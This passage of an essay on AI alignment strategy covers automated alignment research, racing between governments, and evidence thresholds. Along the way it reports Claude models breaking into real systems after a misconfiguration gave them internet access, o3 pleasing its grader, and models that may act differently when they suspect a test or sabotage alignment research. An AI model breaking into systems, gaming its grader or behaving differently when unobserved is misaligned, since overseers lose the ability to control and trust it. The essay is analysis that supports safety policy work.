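Another of their experiments comes closer to superalignment. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that was used to judge its success, and the two models were almost equally capable, at 156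 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. The experiment is therefore little evidence about aligning a system far more capable than its supervisor.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI tries to sabotage it. The plan is for each generation of AI to gather evidence about whether the next one is safe. Someone then has to use this evidence to estimate how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. No benchmark can score that judgement, and people are often bad at making it. If the AIs doing the research are trained to produce work that people find convincing, their remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice.

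AI researchers may also share blind spots. Suppose ten studies all find that a new system is safe, and that each would have found this half the time even if alignment were hard. If their errors are independent, the ten results reduce a 20 percent chance of hard alignment to about one in 4,000. If all ten depend on one assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the chance is still 11 percent. Copies of one AI model, trained on the same data, are especially likely to make the same mistake.

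Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments showed otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on finding their mistakes this way, because the experiment that reveals a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

The two papers don't really conflict. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they accept that their results may not extend to research that is harder to check. They also didn't test whether their improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 try harder to please its grader.

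Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and thinks there is "a real shot" at it. He expects AI to take over empirical research first, because experiments can show whether the work is good. People could then use large amounts of this research to find better ways of checking more conceptual work. For example, they could give physicists who don't know string theory an AI that does, and test whether a supervision method lets them reproduce recent results the AI has never seen. Success would be much better evidence about superalignment than a lower rate of flattery.

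Carlsmith's plan could fail because people can't evaluate the research, because the AIs sabotage it, or because there isn't enough time, computing power or effort. The Anthropic fellows' results make evaluation look more manageable for failures that people can already measure, but the research would still need time. Carlsmith thinks rushing through automated alignment research while AI rapidly improves itself would be extremely dangerous, even if the AI researchers were as good as the best human researchers.

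Harder problems will also take longer to study. In 48 hours, an agent that tests one method at a time can try at most 96 methods if each test takes half an hour, but just one if a failure appears only after a model has worked alone for two days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### How racing makes alignment harder

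The difficulty of alignment depends partly on how fast developers go, because a method that works after a year of testing may fail after only two months of testing. The break-even calculation left this out by assuming that racing can't change the difficulty.

Suppose a government believes there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is hard. That is below the one-in-seven threshold, so it races, expecting to reduce the risk of disaster by 1.5 points. But racing leaves less time for testing, and in another 10 percent of cases this makes developers fail where they would otherwise have succeeded. Racing therefore does harm in 20 percent of cases and adds 2 points of risk on average. The government should have estimated the chance that alignment would be too hard to solve at racing speed.

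Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long a problem can go unnoticed. An outside company had built hacking exercises in which Claude models were supposed to have no internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access, and in four cases they broke into real systems. One case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August while collecting records for METR. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5. If AI is improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates it is at Anthropic, a seven-month delay covers as much progress as 14 months used to.

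Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is reassuring, but a developer in a hurry might skip such a search or release the next model before finishing it.

Racing can undermine automated research too. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe works best if each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the one that checks it, and a developer that skips stages to save time widens that gap. The people who review the AIs' work will also be under pressure to approve it quickly, just when there is far more of it to read.

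Getting to more capable AI quickly could also make alignment easier, because more capable models are better at alignment research. Bostrom's plan to hurry towards AGI and then pause relies on this, and the fellows' results give it some support. But a developer benefits only if it pauses long enough for those models to do the research before it builds superintelligence.

### Findings that should change the strategy

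Before superintelligence exists, researchers could learn much more about how hard alignment is. The table lists some things they could measure and how the results should affect a government's choice.

| What researchers measure | Reason to slow down | Reason to worry less |
|---|---|---|
| How a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test | It breaks rules much more often | It behaves the same |
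| Whether auditors can find a flaw that colleagues have trained into a model | They usually miss it | They nearly always find it |
| Whether reviewers can find errors planted in AI-written alignment research | The most serious errors get through | They catch almost all of them |
| Whether alignment training survives further reinforcement learning | The model goes back to pleasing its grader | The improvement lasts |
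| Whether researchers can predict how the next model will behave | It fails in ways nobody expected | Predictions hold for several generations |

The effect of suspicion is probably the most urgent of these to measure, because the result would help settle the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Successful predictions over several generations would be the best evidence about superintelligence, but they take the longest to collect, and a race shortens the time between generations.

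If results are bad, a government that is racing should move towards a joint slowdown, or towards a moratorium if the problems persist. A government that has adopted a moratorium should move towards cooperation if results are good, but good results alone don't justify racing, because racing also has to reduce the other dangers on balance.

A state that is already racing might ignore evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose its leaders would accept another 3 percentage points of risk in order to win. The highest chance of hard alignment at which they would still race then rises from 14 to 21 percent, so a discovery that raised that chance from 10 to 20 percent wouldn't change their minds. They could also find an expert who read the evidence differently, since Anthropic and AISI disagree about models they have both tested.

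Vague thresholds make this easier. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each new model "and then we vibe", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He wants to know what test result would have made the company apply its stricter biology threshold. A government in a race would be just as free to decide that a bad result did not meet the threshold.

Governments and companies have stopped AI systems before. American officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI paused Astra before releasing it. But those interruptions lasted only weeks, and nobody had to accept that a rival country might get ahead for good.

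A government would be more likely to act on evidence that alignment is hard if it decided and published in advance which results would make it slow down, and let evaluators outside the project judge whether those results had occurred. It should also share that evidence with its rivals. A racing state would normally keep its discoveries secret, but it gains nothing if China loses control of a superintelligence because China didn't know the danger. China might suspect a trick, so the evidence would have to come from experiments that Chinese researchers could repeat on their own models.

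A government that doubts it would stop racing on evidence that alignment is hard should choose its strategy as though no such evidence will come. If the chance of hard alignment is 20 percent, it should not start the race. A government confident that it would respond to new evidence has more freedom, but it too should begin with cooperation, which is easier to abandon than a race.
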